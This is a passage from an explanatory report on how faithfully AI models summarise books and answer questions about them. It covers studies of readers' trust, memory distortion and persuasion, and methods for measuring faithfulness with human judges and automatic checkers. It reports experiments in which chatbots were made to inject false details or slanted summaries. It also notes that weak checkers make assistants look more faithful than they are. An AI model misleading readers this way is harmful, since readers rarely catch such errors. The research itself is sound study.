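An author can still buy the ebook and ask questions, as any reader can. But the answers may vary. If the assistant makes a particular mistake in a fraction $q$ of its answers, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once in $n$ attempts is

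$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

An author would have to ask a question 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that appears in one answer in ten, and 149 times for a mistake that appears in one in 50. If the company then announced a fix, a single correct answer would be little evidence that it had worked, and the author would have to ask about as many times again. The mistake might also appear more or less often depending on how the question is worded.

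Revising the book works only when the mistake is in the book, as it was for Rosenbaum. Illingworth had nothing to revise, because the summary misrepresented a correct paper. A new edition that states a misunderstood point more plainly might help an assistant that reads the new text, but it would not correct answers given from memory.

Some services allow a book to be withdrawn, though Spotify warns that the change can take up to 72 hours to show. Withdrawal stops accurate summaries as well as inaccurate ones, and it has no effect on other companies' assistants.

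So far, public pressure has changed how products work more than it has corrected particular answers. In 2009 it got authors a setting to turn text-to-speech on or off, and complaints about spoilers seem to have led Amazon to restrict Ask this Book to the pages already read. Cader (2025), in *Amazon Has Constrained "Ask This Book"*, reported that change while the Guild was still objecting. An author complaining about one wrong answer has much less leverage, and even a successful complaint may not help the reader who received that answer. A company could send that reader a correction only if it had kept a record of the answer and knew who had asked.

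## How readers respond to AI accounts of a text

An unfaithful answer does more harm when the reader doesn't notice the mistake. Experiments suggest that readers miss many mistakes, although most used research abstracts, short articles or videos rather than books.

### Whether readers can recognise AI writing

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked whether specialists could recognise AI-written abstracts in their own field. They chose 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release. For each paper, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now well out of date, wrote one abstract from the paper's text and another by rewriting the original abstract. Most of the 69 participants had or were working towards a doctorate, and each assessed abstracts of three papers.

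About half the participants had to guess where each abstract came from. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. They identified only three of the 33 abstracts the model had written from the paper, and took 20 for the authors' own work. One participant attributed such an abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Another attributed "unnecessarily complicated phrases" to AI when a person had written them.

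The participants also rated how much they trusted each abstract, on a scale from -2 to 2. Those who didn't know the source gave the fully AI-written abstracts an average of 0.51 and the authors' own 0.38, which is not a meaningful difference. Those who knew the source gave them 0.54 and 0.78, respectively. Akpinar and colleagues report that people liked the AI-edited abstracts best, choosing them 45% of the time, but that preference came from participants who knew the source. The others had no significant preference, so the label seems to have mattered more than the writing.

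People who ask an assistant about a book already know that AI wrote the answer, so they don't need to recognise AI writing. But like these participants, who had the title and abstract but not the paper, they are judging an account without the full text. Even specialists in that position can judge only whether the account is clear and plausible, which an unfaithful account can also be.

### When a summary contradicts what someone remembers

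Remembering the original gives people only weak protection against an inaccurate summary. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed 331 people a short animated video in which a car approaches a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign and hits a pedestrian. A day or two later, the participants read a summary of the video and answered 12 questions about what they had seen. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign.

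According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), it made no difference whether participants believed an AI or a person had written the summary, how much they trusted AI, or how familiar they were with it.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out that the researchers had planted the wrong sign by editing AI-written summaries. The experiment therefore measures how an error affects a reader, not how often errors occur. In a separate test, ChatGPT and a lightweight Gemini model wrote 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 of them left out the collision. But describing a video is a different task from reporting a text, so this result doesn't show how often summaries of books omit the main event.

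The gap of 39 percentage points also overstates the harm a little. Every participant read a summary, so the gap combines the harm from a wrong summary with the help from a right one. A participant who had never noticed the sign could also have chosen the one in the summary, in which case the summary supplied a missing detail rather than replacing a memory.

Sim and colleagues gave people the summary just before the memory test, which probably made the effect larger. Their experiment is modelled on 1978 work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, who showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident. According to SmarterArticles, misleading information distorted people's memories more when they received it just before the test than straight after the slides.

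*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a book because the original was a text. The 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it. For some participants, the report contained false details, which impaired their memory of the first account and influenced how they saw the incident. Actively looking for errors and watching footage from a police officer's body camera were both largely effective safeguards.

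The participants who resisted the false sign could do so because they had seen the real one. Someone who has never opened the book has no earlier memory to distort, and no reason to resist when an assistant says that Ruth Calder believes trade follows the car. These experiments therefore probably understate how readily newcomers accept an error. They apply more directly to people who read a book some time ago, such as a student revising for an exam.

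Readers may also be unreliable judges of AI accounts. The people who checked summaries of novels for Kim and colleagues had finished the books before they saw the claims, but a plausible false claim could still have changed what they remembered. They had a searchable copy of the book, which would have protected them only when they used it. If they sometimes didn't, the true error rates are a little higher than the published ones.

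### Trust, warnings and checking

BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) surveyed 2,000 UK adults in May 2025. Just over a third said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did about half of those under 35. The joint EBU and BBC report on errors in news answers gives the same figure but words it as "completely trust". Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* puts it at 42%, which doesn't match either report. The same number appears in YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?*, but for a different question. In that February 2025 poll of 2,001 British adults, 42% found AI summaries in search results trustworthy and 35% did not.

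None of these figures is about books, and readers may trust an account of a novel more or less than they trust a news summary. An error in the news can affect a vote or a medical decision, but few people expect a mistake about a plot to harm them, so they may well check answers about books less.

Even for news, people are more cautious in principle than in practice. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 64% agreed that it's important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% said they would question the information in an AI summary. One man in the accompanying discussion groups said that most people "skim and don't notice small errors". The survey relied on what people said about their behaviour and did not observe whether they checked summaries.

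Half of the survey's respondents saw an AI news summary with a note saying what types of errors journalists had found in it. After this warning, the share who disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points. In the discussion groups, however, some people went back to skimming when a later summary looked tidy and named familiar sources.

The note was much more specific than the usual chat-window warning that AI can make mistakes, because it concerned that particular summary, which people had already checked. An assistant can't attach such a note to an answer that nobody has checked. Active error monitoring, which helped in the police-report experiment, is easier to reproduce, since readers can look for mistakes without knowing whether there are any. Merely learning that AI wrote a text appears to do little, as it didn't protect memory in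 the road-sign experiment.

Visible sources can discourage readers from checking a claim. According to BBC and Ipsos, people scan a summary for dates, figures and named sources, and accept it more readily when they find them. A page reference in an answer about a book could have the same effect on someone who doesn't look it up. As the tests of quotations showed, the passage may not be there or may not support the claim.

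The evidence on whether people look beyond the AI's answer is mixed and indirect. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* argues that ordinary web search makes students open and compare pages, while a finished answer lets them skip this. But *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people's browsing, found that those who used language models explored more of the web, though curious people may just do more of both. Visiting more websites also doesn't mean they opened the source behind a particular claim, which for a book may mean buying it.

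Readers who notice an error don't always blame the assistant. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The focus groups were more inclined to blame the named source for errors that changed a story's meaning than for slips such as a wrong date. If the same holds for books, readers may blame an author for a foolish opinion that appears only in the assistant's answer.

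### What people learn from a summary

An accurate summary can teach facts very well. In two experiments reported in *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had people read a short history of an event and then answer factual questions about it. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle general strike of 1919, either in a summary by GPT-4o or in a post by experts at the University of Washington. The second had about 1,900 participants and compared GPT-4o summaries with Wikipedia text on the strike and on student protests in 1968.

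The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries did 0.48 standard deviations better, a moderate effect. Labeling the text as AI-written made no significant difference. Karell and colleagues suspect that these readers did better because the AI texts were easier to read, with shorter sentences than Wikipedia's.

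However, the design did not test the main danger, which is a summary that omits or misstates what the reader needs to know. The researchers made sure that every text contained the answers to the questions, and in the first experiment they gave GPT-4o those answers before it wrote. The texts were also all about the same length, none of them was a book, and participants answered the questions immediately after reading.

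Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. People who learned about a topic from an AI synthesis developed shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun propose that this is because searchers have to find sources and fit them together themselves.

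Some of the evidence for this comes from advice that participants wrote after their research. In the study described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people rated this advice without knowing how its writers had prepared. They found the advice written after using AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, which PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes as a weakness. People with a personal reason to learn might work harder with either tool.

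The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can remember more facts from a clear summary and still be less able to use them. Reading a book requires even more piecing together than searching the web, since the argument may develop over 300 pages. If Melumad and Yun's explanation is right, an assistant's account of a difficult book could leave someone able to state its thesis but not to defend it against an objection. This is an extrapolation, because no one in these experiments read a whole book for comparison.

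### Accurate summaries that change opinions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether a summary can sway readers without containing a false statement. The events, types of text and sample size match those of the second history experiment, so the results appear to come from the same readers. After each text, 1,912 people gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

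Readers of the Wikipedia articles averaged 3.47. Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Readers averaged 3.67 when the researchers had the model write from a liberal point of view and 3.36 when they had it write from a conservative one. All the versions were factually accurate.

The shift from the ordinary summaries is small. It was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and the experiment covered two events and one old model. Karell, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound if people often ask chatbots for facts, though the experiment didn't test repeated use. Because Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, the difference shows that the framing had an effect but not which version was fairer.

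Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found larger effects with summaries that took a side. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and the control pages had none. The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations. Negative numbers indicate shifts against the thing described.

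| What people reported | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | -0.27 |
| What they intended to do | 0.09 (not significant) | -0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 (not significant) | -0.23 |

The researchers found no significant difference when they directly compared summaries of harms with summaries of benefits on the last two measures, although summaries of harms appeared to have a stronger effect. Summaries of benefits influenced attitudes more among people who knew little about the issue and among those who generally trusted AI. Someone asking about a book they haven't read on an unfamiliar subject is quite likely to be in the first group and may be in both.

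A faithful account of a persuasive book ought to persuade some people, so a change of opinion isn't in itself a sign of distortion. It is a problem when the persuasion comes from the summary rather than the author, for example because the summary drops the author's reservations. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a small experiment that suggests how strong this effect might be. The 70 participants read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading the original. In ScienceBlog's example, the summary praises a headlamp and leaves out the reviewer's complaints about its headband and charging port.

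An account of Calder's book that omits the new railway station would similarly mislead readers about car-free streets. A town councillor who read it might vote to close a street to cars, expecting a rise in takings that Calder never promised.

### Reviewers, teachers and study guides

People relied on second-hand accounts of books long before AI assistants existed. A reviewer may have skimmed the last chapters, and a teacher may be repeating a study guide from memory. Readers of a translation depend on it even more, since they have no other version of the text. The fair comparison for an assistant's account is therefore often another imperfect account.

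On faithfulness alone, the evidence described earlier favours careful professionals over AI models. Medical experts were less likely than models to broaden a study's conclusions, and editors summarised novels more faithfully. But the result might be different for less careful work, such as a hurried review or a cheap study guide. For example, the volunteers who write Wikipedia's plot summaries skipped more chapters than GPT 5.4 did.

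Human intermediaries have a clearer advantage in accountability. A reviewer signs the review, and regular readers learn what that reviewer tends to like. In its February 2025 research on assistants, the BBC contrasted news outlets that acknowledge and correct their errors with AI applications that have no mechanism for doing so. The BBC has an obvious interest in that contrast, but it is hard to dispute for books, because authors rarely see the answers.

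Errors are also easier to correct when every reader sees the same text. A teacher who spots a mistake in a study guide can warn a whole class, and the publisher can fix it in the next printing. An assistant may give two students different answers to the same question, and a warning about one answer won't necessarily help the student who got the other. A company can change its model faster than a publisher can reprint a book, but it first has to learn of the error.

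Scale matters because of how errors combine. Suppose a reader wants to know whether Calder opposes cars, and each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of getting this wrong, independently of the others. If the reader goes with the majority, the chance of being misled is

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028,$$

or about 3%. Now suppose instead that the reader asks one assistant three times, and there is a 10% chance that its model has learned a wrong account of the book. If it has, all three answers will probably agree, and the chance of being misled stays near 10%. Reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they read the same publicity material and sometimes each other. But a popular assistant could give the same wrong account to most of the people who ask, and they would find that their friends had heard it too.

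### Readers who would not open the book

Many people who ask an assistant about a book were never going to read it, which may be because it is too long, too technical or not available in a language they know. For them, an account of Calder's argument that contains a few errors may be clearly better than no account. Karell and colleagues found that accurate AI summaries improved recall for men and women and at every level of income, education and digital skill, so the benefit doesn't seem to go only to people who already learn easily. The improvement wasn't statistically reliable for Black participants, but there were only 115 of them.

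Research on teaching suggests the same. *The calculator analogy* cites four 2025 reviews, each combining many studies, that link the use of language models in education with moderate to large gains in achievement. It treats these findings as provisional. They concern education in general, where a teacher often chooses the task and checks the work, while a person asking about a book at home has no teacher to do either.

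People who would otherwise have read the book save perhaps ten hours, but they get errors they can't see and, if Melumad and Yun are right, a shallower understanding. The same answer can therefore help one person and leave another worse off in some ways, which average scores don't show.

An assistant can also answer follow-up questions, which a printed guide can't. A reader who doesn't understand why Calder mentions the railway station can ask, then ask for a simpler explanation. This could expose a mistake, for instance if the reader asks for the passage and it turns out to be Ellery's. But conversation can also make a mistake more convincing. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read articles and then either read an AI summary of them or discussed them with a chatbot. For some participants,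 the researchers had the AI mix false details with true ones.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, a study of 180 participants, discussing articles with a misleading chatbot made false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading the articles alone. Misleading summaries had a much smaller effect. The chatbot was designed to introduce errors, so an ordinary assistant should do less harm. But the participants had just read the articles, while someone who asks five questions about an unread book, each building on the last answer, has only the conversation to rely on.

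## How to measure faithfulness to a book

Readers miss many of the errors in AI accounts of a text, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of faithfulness. Someone has to compare the answers with the book. People who know the book do this best, but they are slow, so researchers often use an automatic checker, a model or program that checks whether the source supports a claim. Checkers also make many mistakes on books, and a checker's score means little until someone has measured how often it is wrong.

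### How well checkers do on whole books

Kim and colleagues tested several checkers on claims that their readers had already labeled. To save money, they used seven of the shorter books, with 654 claims labeled faithful and 69 labeled unfaithful. They left out claims with only partial support, which would probably have been harder to classify.

Claude 3 Opus did best when it received the whole book with one claim at a time. It flagged 72 claims as unfaithful and was right about 41 of them, so its precision was 57%. It caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims, so its recall was 59%. Its F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as in the citation tests, was about 0.58.

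The checker gave the right verdict on 92% of the claims, but a checker that approved every claim would have scored 90%, so accuracy alone would have hidden the problem.

| Checker | What it received with the claim | F1 on unfaithful claims (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages from a keyword search | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The passages that human readers had quoted | 25.9 |
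| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 58.2 |

The readers' quotations helped little. They were short and often referred to a character only as "she", which was enough for someone who had read the book but not for a model that hadn't. Some claims had no quotable evidence. One reader said of a very general claim, "I could recite the entire book." Three quarters of the unfaithful claims that Claude missed required indirect reasoning to refute.

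Whole-book checking also saved little money at 2024 prices. It cost about $1,070 for 723 claims, or $1.48 each, while the human labels cost about $1.65 each.

*LongNovel*, from August 2026, tests newer checkers. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English fiction. The passages come in four lengths, from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries are unfaithful, with eight types of error: wrong people or places, wrong numbers, wrong relationships, reversed meanings, altered events, invented events, events in the wrong order and false causes. A checker receives the full passage and judges the summary as a whole.

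The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates on the two kinds of summary:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{unfaithful summaries caught}}{\text{all unfaithful summaries}} + \frac{\text{faithful summaries passed}}{\text{all faithful summaries}}\right)$$

A checker that approves everything gets 0.5, as does one that guesses. These are the results at 100,000 tokens:

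| Checker | Faithful summaries passed | Unfaithful summaries caught | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 84% | 82% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.90) |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 70% | 78% | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.82) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 68% | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 98% | 36% | 0.67 (0.60 to 0.74) |

The intervals are wide because there were only 50 summaries of each kind at this length. Claude and DeepSeek-v3 have the same balanced accuracy, but Claude raises many false alarms while DeepSeek-v3 misses most of the errors. A published checker result should therefore give both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

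The scores also depend on the prompt. Claude's score rose to 0.75 when it had to analyse the summary step by step before giving a verdict. The score fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, when the summary came before the novel's text instead of after it.

Many of the errors are artificial. A model inserted them into human-written summaries to make 20 of the 50 unfaithful summaries at 100,000 tokens, and about half of those in the whole test set. In one altered summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, Fanny Dashwood persuades her husband to provide generously for his sisters, when in the novel she talks him out of it. A model that remembers the novel could catch that error without reading the passage. Natural errors may be vaguer and harder to identify. None of the eight error types covers overstating an argument or attributing an opponent's view to the author, so the test doesn't measure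 how well a checker would do on a book like Ruth Calder's.

Some types of error were much harder to detect than others. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. A wrong number can still be missed when the passage contains several similar ones. In one Chinese novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion, while another 70,000 have gone to a different war. DeepSeek-v4 gave full marks to a summary in which the 70,000 went to fight the rebels.

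The length of the source text may not be the main difficulty for the best checkers. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a large Qwen model judge answers in four languages against short retrieved passages. Its balanced accuracy averaged 77% when they just asked for a verdict and 82% with a scoring method they had trained. The best result on 100,000 tokens of fiction is about the same, though the two tests are too different to compare closely.

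### Why checkers built for short texts fail

Large models are expensive to run on every answer, so companies often use small checkers designed for passages of a page or two. These checkers can fail completely on books. MiniCheck-7B, a popular one, caught none of the 50 unfaithful summaries at 100,000 tokens in *LongNovel*.

The simplest reason checkers miss errors about books is that a book is too long for them to read at once. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu and colleagues compared a checker that reads up to 8,000 tokens with one that reads up to 32,000, on documents averaging about 17,500 tokens. The smaller checker had to truncate 95% of the documents and caught 6% of the errors the researchers had inserted, while the larger one caught 55%. An average novel is about seven times as long as those documents, so even the larger checker would see only about a quarter of it.

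A checker can search the text instead of reading it all. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used this approach with six checkers on science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. For each sentence of a summary, software finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds a few neighbouring ones to each. The checker scores the summary sentence against every such snippet, and the highest score counts:

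$$\text{score}(\text{sentence}) = \max_k \; M(\text{sentence}, \text{snippet}_k)$$

Here $M$ is the checker. Only the best snippet counts, so a true claim can score low when its evidence is spread across the book, as with the claim that Roman and Carver are the same man.

The scores also changed for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The checker AlignScore's average score for the same court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the snippets grew from one sentence to five. Rewording a summary without changing its meaning also shifted the scores, and several checkers handled harmless negations badly, such as changing "he survived" to "he did not die". On the stories and judgments, broad claims that resembled many parts of the source tended to score lower than specific ones.

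Mujahid and colleagues used GPT-4o for the rewording and didn't compare the scores with human judgments, so some of the shifts may reflect real changes in meaning. Still, a checker's score of 0.36 doesn't mean "36% faithful".

### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose a checker is right 83% of the time on faithful and unfaithful claims alike, and 5% of an assistant's claims are unfaithful. With 2,000 claims, one would expect:

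| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Faithful | 323 | 1,577 | 1,900 |
| Total | 406 | 1,594 | 2,000 |

The checker flags 20% of the claims, though only 5% are unfaithful, and only 83 of its 406 flags (about one in five) are correct. False alarms outnumber real errors because there are 19 faithful claims for every unfaithful one. A pass is more useful, since only about 1% of the claims that pass are unfaithful.

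The 83% was measured on whole summaries, half of them unfaithful, and nobody knows whether DeepSeek-v4-flash would do as well on single claims. But the arithmetic holds for any checker with those rates, so balanced accuracy can be a bad way to choose a checker. By the counts above, Claude 3 Opus had a balanced accuracy of 77% on the 723 claims, but it wrongly flagged 5% of the faithful ones. If 5% of claims were unfaithful, about 40% of its flags would be right, twice the share for the checker in the table.

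### Getting from the flagged rate to the true rate

If the checker's error rates are known, one can work backwards. Let $u$ be the true share of unfaithful claims, $s$ the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags, and $c$ the share of faithful claims that it passes. The share it flags, $f$, is made up of real errors and false alarms:

$$f = su + (1-c)(1-u)$$

Solving for $u$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

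$$u = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.203 and the other two are 0.83, so

$$u = \frac{0.203 + 0.83 - 1}{0.83 + 0.83 - 1} = \frac{0.033}{0.66} = 0.05.$$

The estimate depends heavily on $c$, the share of faithful claims that the checker passes. The same flagged rate implies that 9% of claims are unfaithful if $c$ is 86%, but only 0.5% if $c$ is 80%.

Someone has to estimate $s$ and $c$ by comparing the checker's verdicts with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. When the checker has judged a very large number of claims and few of them are unfaithful, nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from $c$, and the standard error is roughly

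$$\frac{1-u}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of faithful claims that people have checked. With 50 of them, as in the novel test, the 95% interval extends 15 percentage points either way, which is useless for a rate near 5%. Getting it down to two points would take about 2,800. People could reach the same precision by labeling about 460 claims chosen at random and ignoring the checker altogether.

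So a checker with these error rates doesn't save any work if it is used only to estimate a low error rate this way. A checker that passed 99% of faithful claims would save work, because about 150 human-checked faithful claims would then be enough, plus some unfaithful ones to estimate $s$. The formula also doesn't account for errors in the human labels, but Kim and colleagues found that two readers of the same book disagreed on about 9% of claims.

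A checker that misses most errors can make an assistant look more faithful than it is. *Catching One in Five (2026)* examines automatic checks on AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, where the checker caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure. As a rough illustration, a reported defect rate of 10% from such a checker could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%. A reported rate near zero doesn't show whether the true rate is low or high. For example, MiniCheck-7B would have reported no errors in a set of novel summaries, half of which were unfaithful.

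Comparing two assistants is riskier still, because the checker may catch a larger share of one assistant's mistakes than the other's. Error rates measured once for the checker may therefore not apply to both. Suppose two assistants are equally unfaithful, but one mostly gets numbers wrong and the other mostly gets events in the wrong order. A checker like GPT-5.2-chat would catch more than twice as many of the first assistant's errors, so the second would look much more faithful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real case with two models answering biology questions. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

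Fiedler recommends checking the error rates separately for each model. A method called PPI++ also performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the error rate in a human-labeled sample, then adjusts it according to whether the checker flags a larger share of claims in the full set than in that sample. The adjustment gives little weight to a weak checker, so a weak checker does little to distort the estimate.

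### Choosing the books

A good measurement of faithfulness to books would rely on human labels and use a checker only to support them, if at all. It would also need a wider range of books than any existing test covers. One workable design has 40 books, ten in each of four groups: famous fiction, unfamiliar fiction, famous works of argument and unfamiliar works of argument.

Famous books belong in the test because people ask about them, and because a model's memory of them can override the text. Unfamiliar books show how well the assistant reads when memory can't help. New books are the safest choice, but they don't stay unfamiliar, so a team will have to buy newer ones to test next year's models. A quick way to check whether an assistant already knows a book is to give it only the title and see how well it answers the questions.

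Works of argument are hard to include in a test because fewer people have read any given one, and because a reader needs more time to decide whether an author really holds a view than to recall a plot detail such as a marriage. But a test without them can't measure misattribution to the author or overstatement of a thesis, which are probably the errors that non-fiction authors care about most.

The four groups should have separate scores. A single average depends on how many books of each kind the team bought, and it could hide the fact that an assistant is excellent on novels and poor on arguments. It's also better to upload the whole file, including the acknowledgements and author biography, because that's what readers do.

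### Choosing the questions

Researchers who write their own questions tend to write ones with short, checkable answers. Real readers ask other things, such as why a character left or whether the author is too hard on economists. The company that runs an assistant has the best collection of such questions, but using it raises privacy problems, and outsiders can't get it. It is easier to ask people who are reading one of the books to write down a question whenever they would have asked an assistant.

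The drawback of real questions is that many are vague and popular ones recur. Some also contain a mistake, as when a reader asks why Calder believes trade follows the car. The researchers should leave those mistakes in, because how an assistant handles them is part of what readers experience. They can add their own questions on topics readers seldom ask about, provided they report those results separately.

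Some test questions must have no answer in the book, as in the tests with generated documents. For a real book, someone who knows it well has to confirm that it doesn't answer each of these questions, and search the text for synonyms. It also helps to pair each unanswerable question with a similar one that the book answers.

The researchers should ask the questions in the product that readers use, start a new conversation each time, and record the date and the subscription plan. Asking a tenth of the questions three times would show how much the answers vary.

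### Labeling the answers

Next, a model or a person splits each answer into atomic claims. This makes isolated errors harder to overlook, but the splitting can introduce new ones. For example, if an assistant writes, "Ellery told the council that trade follows the car," and the splitter shortens this to "Trade follows the car", the splitter has caused attribution drift in an answer that had none. The instructions therefore have to require the splitter to keep the speaker, the hedges and any conditions with each claim, and someone has to compare a sample of the claims with the original answers.

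A single label of "faithful" or "unfaithful" would lump very different mistakes together. Four labels keep them apart:

| Label | Question for the judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the book state or imply this? | Answering "no" requires knowing the whole book |
| Attribution | Does the person named hold this view? | Irony, and opponents whom the author quotes at length |
| Strength | Is the claim as broad and as certain as in the book? | Judges disagree about small changes in wording |
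| Omission | Does the answer leave out something that changes its meaning? | Someone has to decide what a good answer needs |

Judges check each claim for support, attribution and strength, and the whole answer for omissions. Take the answer "Calder shows that closing the street raised takings by a tenth." The book supports the figure, and Calder is the right person, but the claim is too strong, and the answer omits the railway station. A judge with only one label to give might reasonably call the answer either faithful or unfaithful.

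To label omissions consistently, a reader should list the essential points for each question before seeing any answers. For a question about Harwick's shops, the list would include the rise in takings and the station. Making the list adds perhaps ten minutes per question, and two readers may draw up different lists. Without one, though, readers tend to label only the omissions they happen to notice.

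### Severity and abstention

Counting unfaithful claims gives a wrong date for a minor scene the same weight as a wrong ending. To separate them, judges can mark an error as serious if someone who relied on it would give a friend a wrong account of the book.

Whether a serious error is three times or ten times as bad as a minor one is a value judgment, and a company could pick the weight that favours its own product. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see the results, and publish the unweighted counts as well.

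Results should list abstentions in their own columns, with correct refusals separate from needless ones. A needless refusal is a mild failure, because the reader knows to look elsewhere. The drawback of separate columns is that they don't give a single overall score.

### Who should judge, and which claims

The best judges are people who have already read the book for their own reasons. At the rate that Kim and colleagues paid, having judges check nearly 5,000 claims about 40 books would cost $8,000, with each claim taking five to six minutes. Works of argument and the extra labels would raise the cost. A second reader for a few books in each group would show how often the judges disagree.

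Authors know best what they meant, so their judgments are especially valuable for labels of attribution and strength. But they also have a reputation to protect, and may object to a fair account of a weak argument. A sensible compromise is for authors to judge a small share of the claims that ordinary readers also judge. Neither group should know which assistant wrote an answer.

If the budget is too small for people to check every claim, a checker can help choose which ones they look at. Checking only the flagged claims would not show what the checker missed. In the example with 2,000 claims, people could check all 406 flagged claims and a random tenth of the rest, then count each error found in that tenth as ten. That takes about 565 labels instead of 2,000, but the estimate of how many errors the checker missed would be based on only one or two found in the sample.

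The random choice is essential. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling (2026)*, which concerns harmful posts on a platform, points out that a checker's error rates on a convenient sample may differ from its rates on the material being measured. Likewise, error rates from plot summaries shouldn't be used to correct results on answers about economics.

### Counting books rather than claims

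Errors cluster within books, as they did in the summaries of novels, so 50 claims about one novel contain less information than 50 claims about 50 novels. If each book has $k$ claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between claims about the same book, the variance of the estimated error rate grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

If a test checks 50 claims from each of 40 books, and errors within the same book have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the estimated error rate is 3.45 times what it would be if the claims were independent. The 2,000 claims therefore give about as much precision as 580 independent ones. For an error rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is 1.8 percentage points rather than 1.0.

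One can calculate the interval without estimating $\rho$ by drawing 40 books at random from the 40, allowing repeats, calculating the error rate from all the claims about the books drawn, and repeating this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* uses this method with 82 scientific papers instead of books. It also redraws the checker's error rates each time, so the interval includes the uncertainty in those rates.

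For a fixed number of claims, it's better to cover more books with fewer claims about each. With 80 books and 25 claims each, the same 2,000 claims would give about as much precision as 910 independent ones. But every additional book needs a copy, a set of questions and someone who has read it, so a team with a small budget may have to use fewer books and accept the wider margin of error.

### Two assistants, scored eight ways

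Suppose a team asks two invented assistants, Folio and Verso, the same 200 questions about some books. The books contain answers to 160 of the questions but not to the other 40. Folio writes long answers and rarely declines to answer, while Verso writes short answers and often declines.

The first four rows of the table cover answers to questions that the books answer. A response is right if it answers such a question without making an unfaithful claim, or if it refuses a question that the book doesn't answer. A response is wrong if it makes an unfaithful claim or invents an answer. A needless refusal counts as neither right nor wrong.

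| Scoring rule | Folio | Verso | Better |
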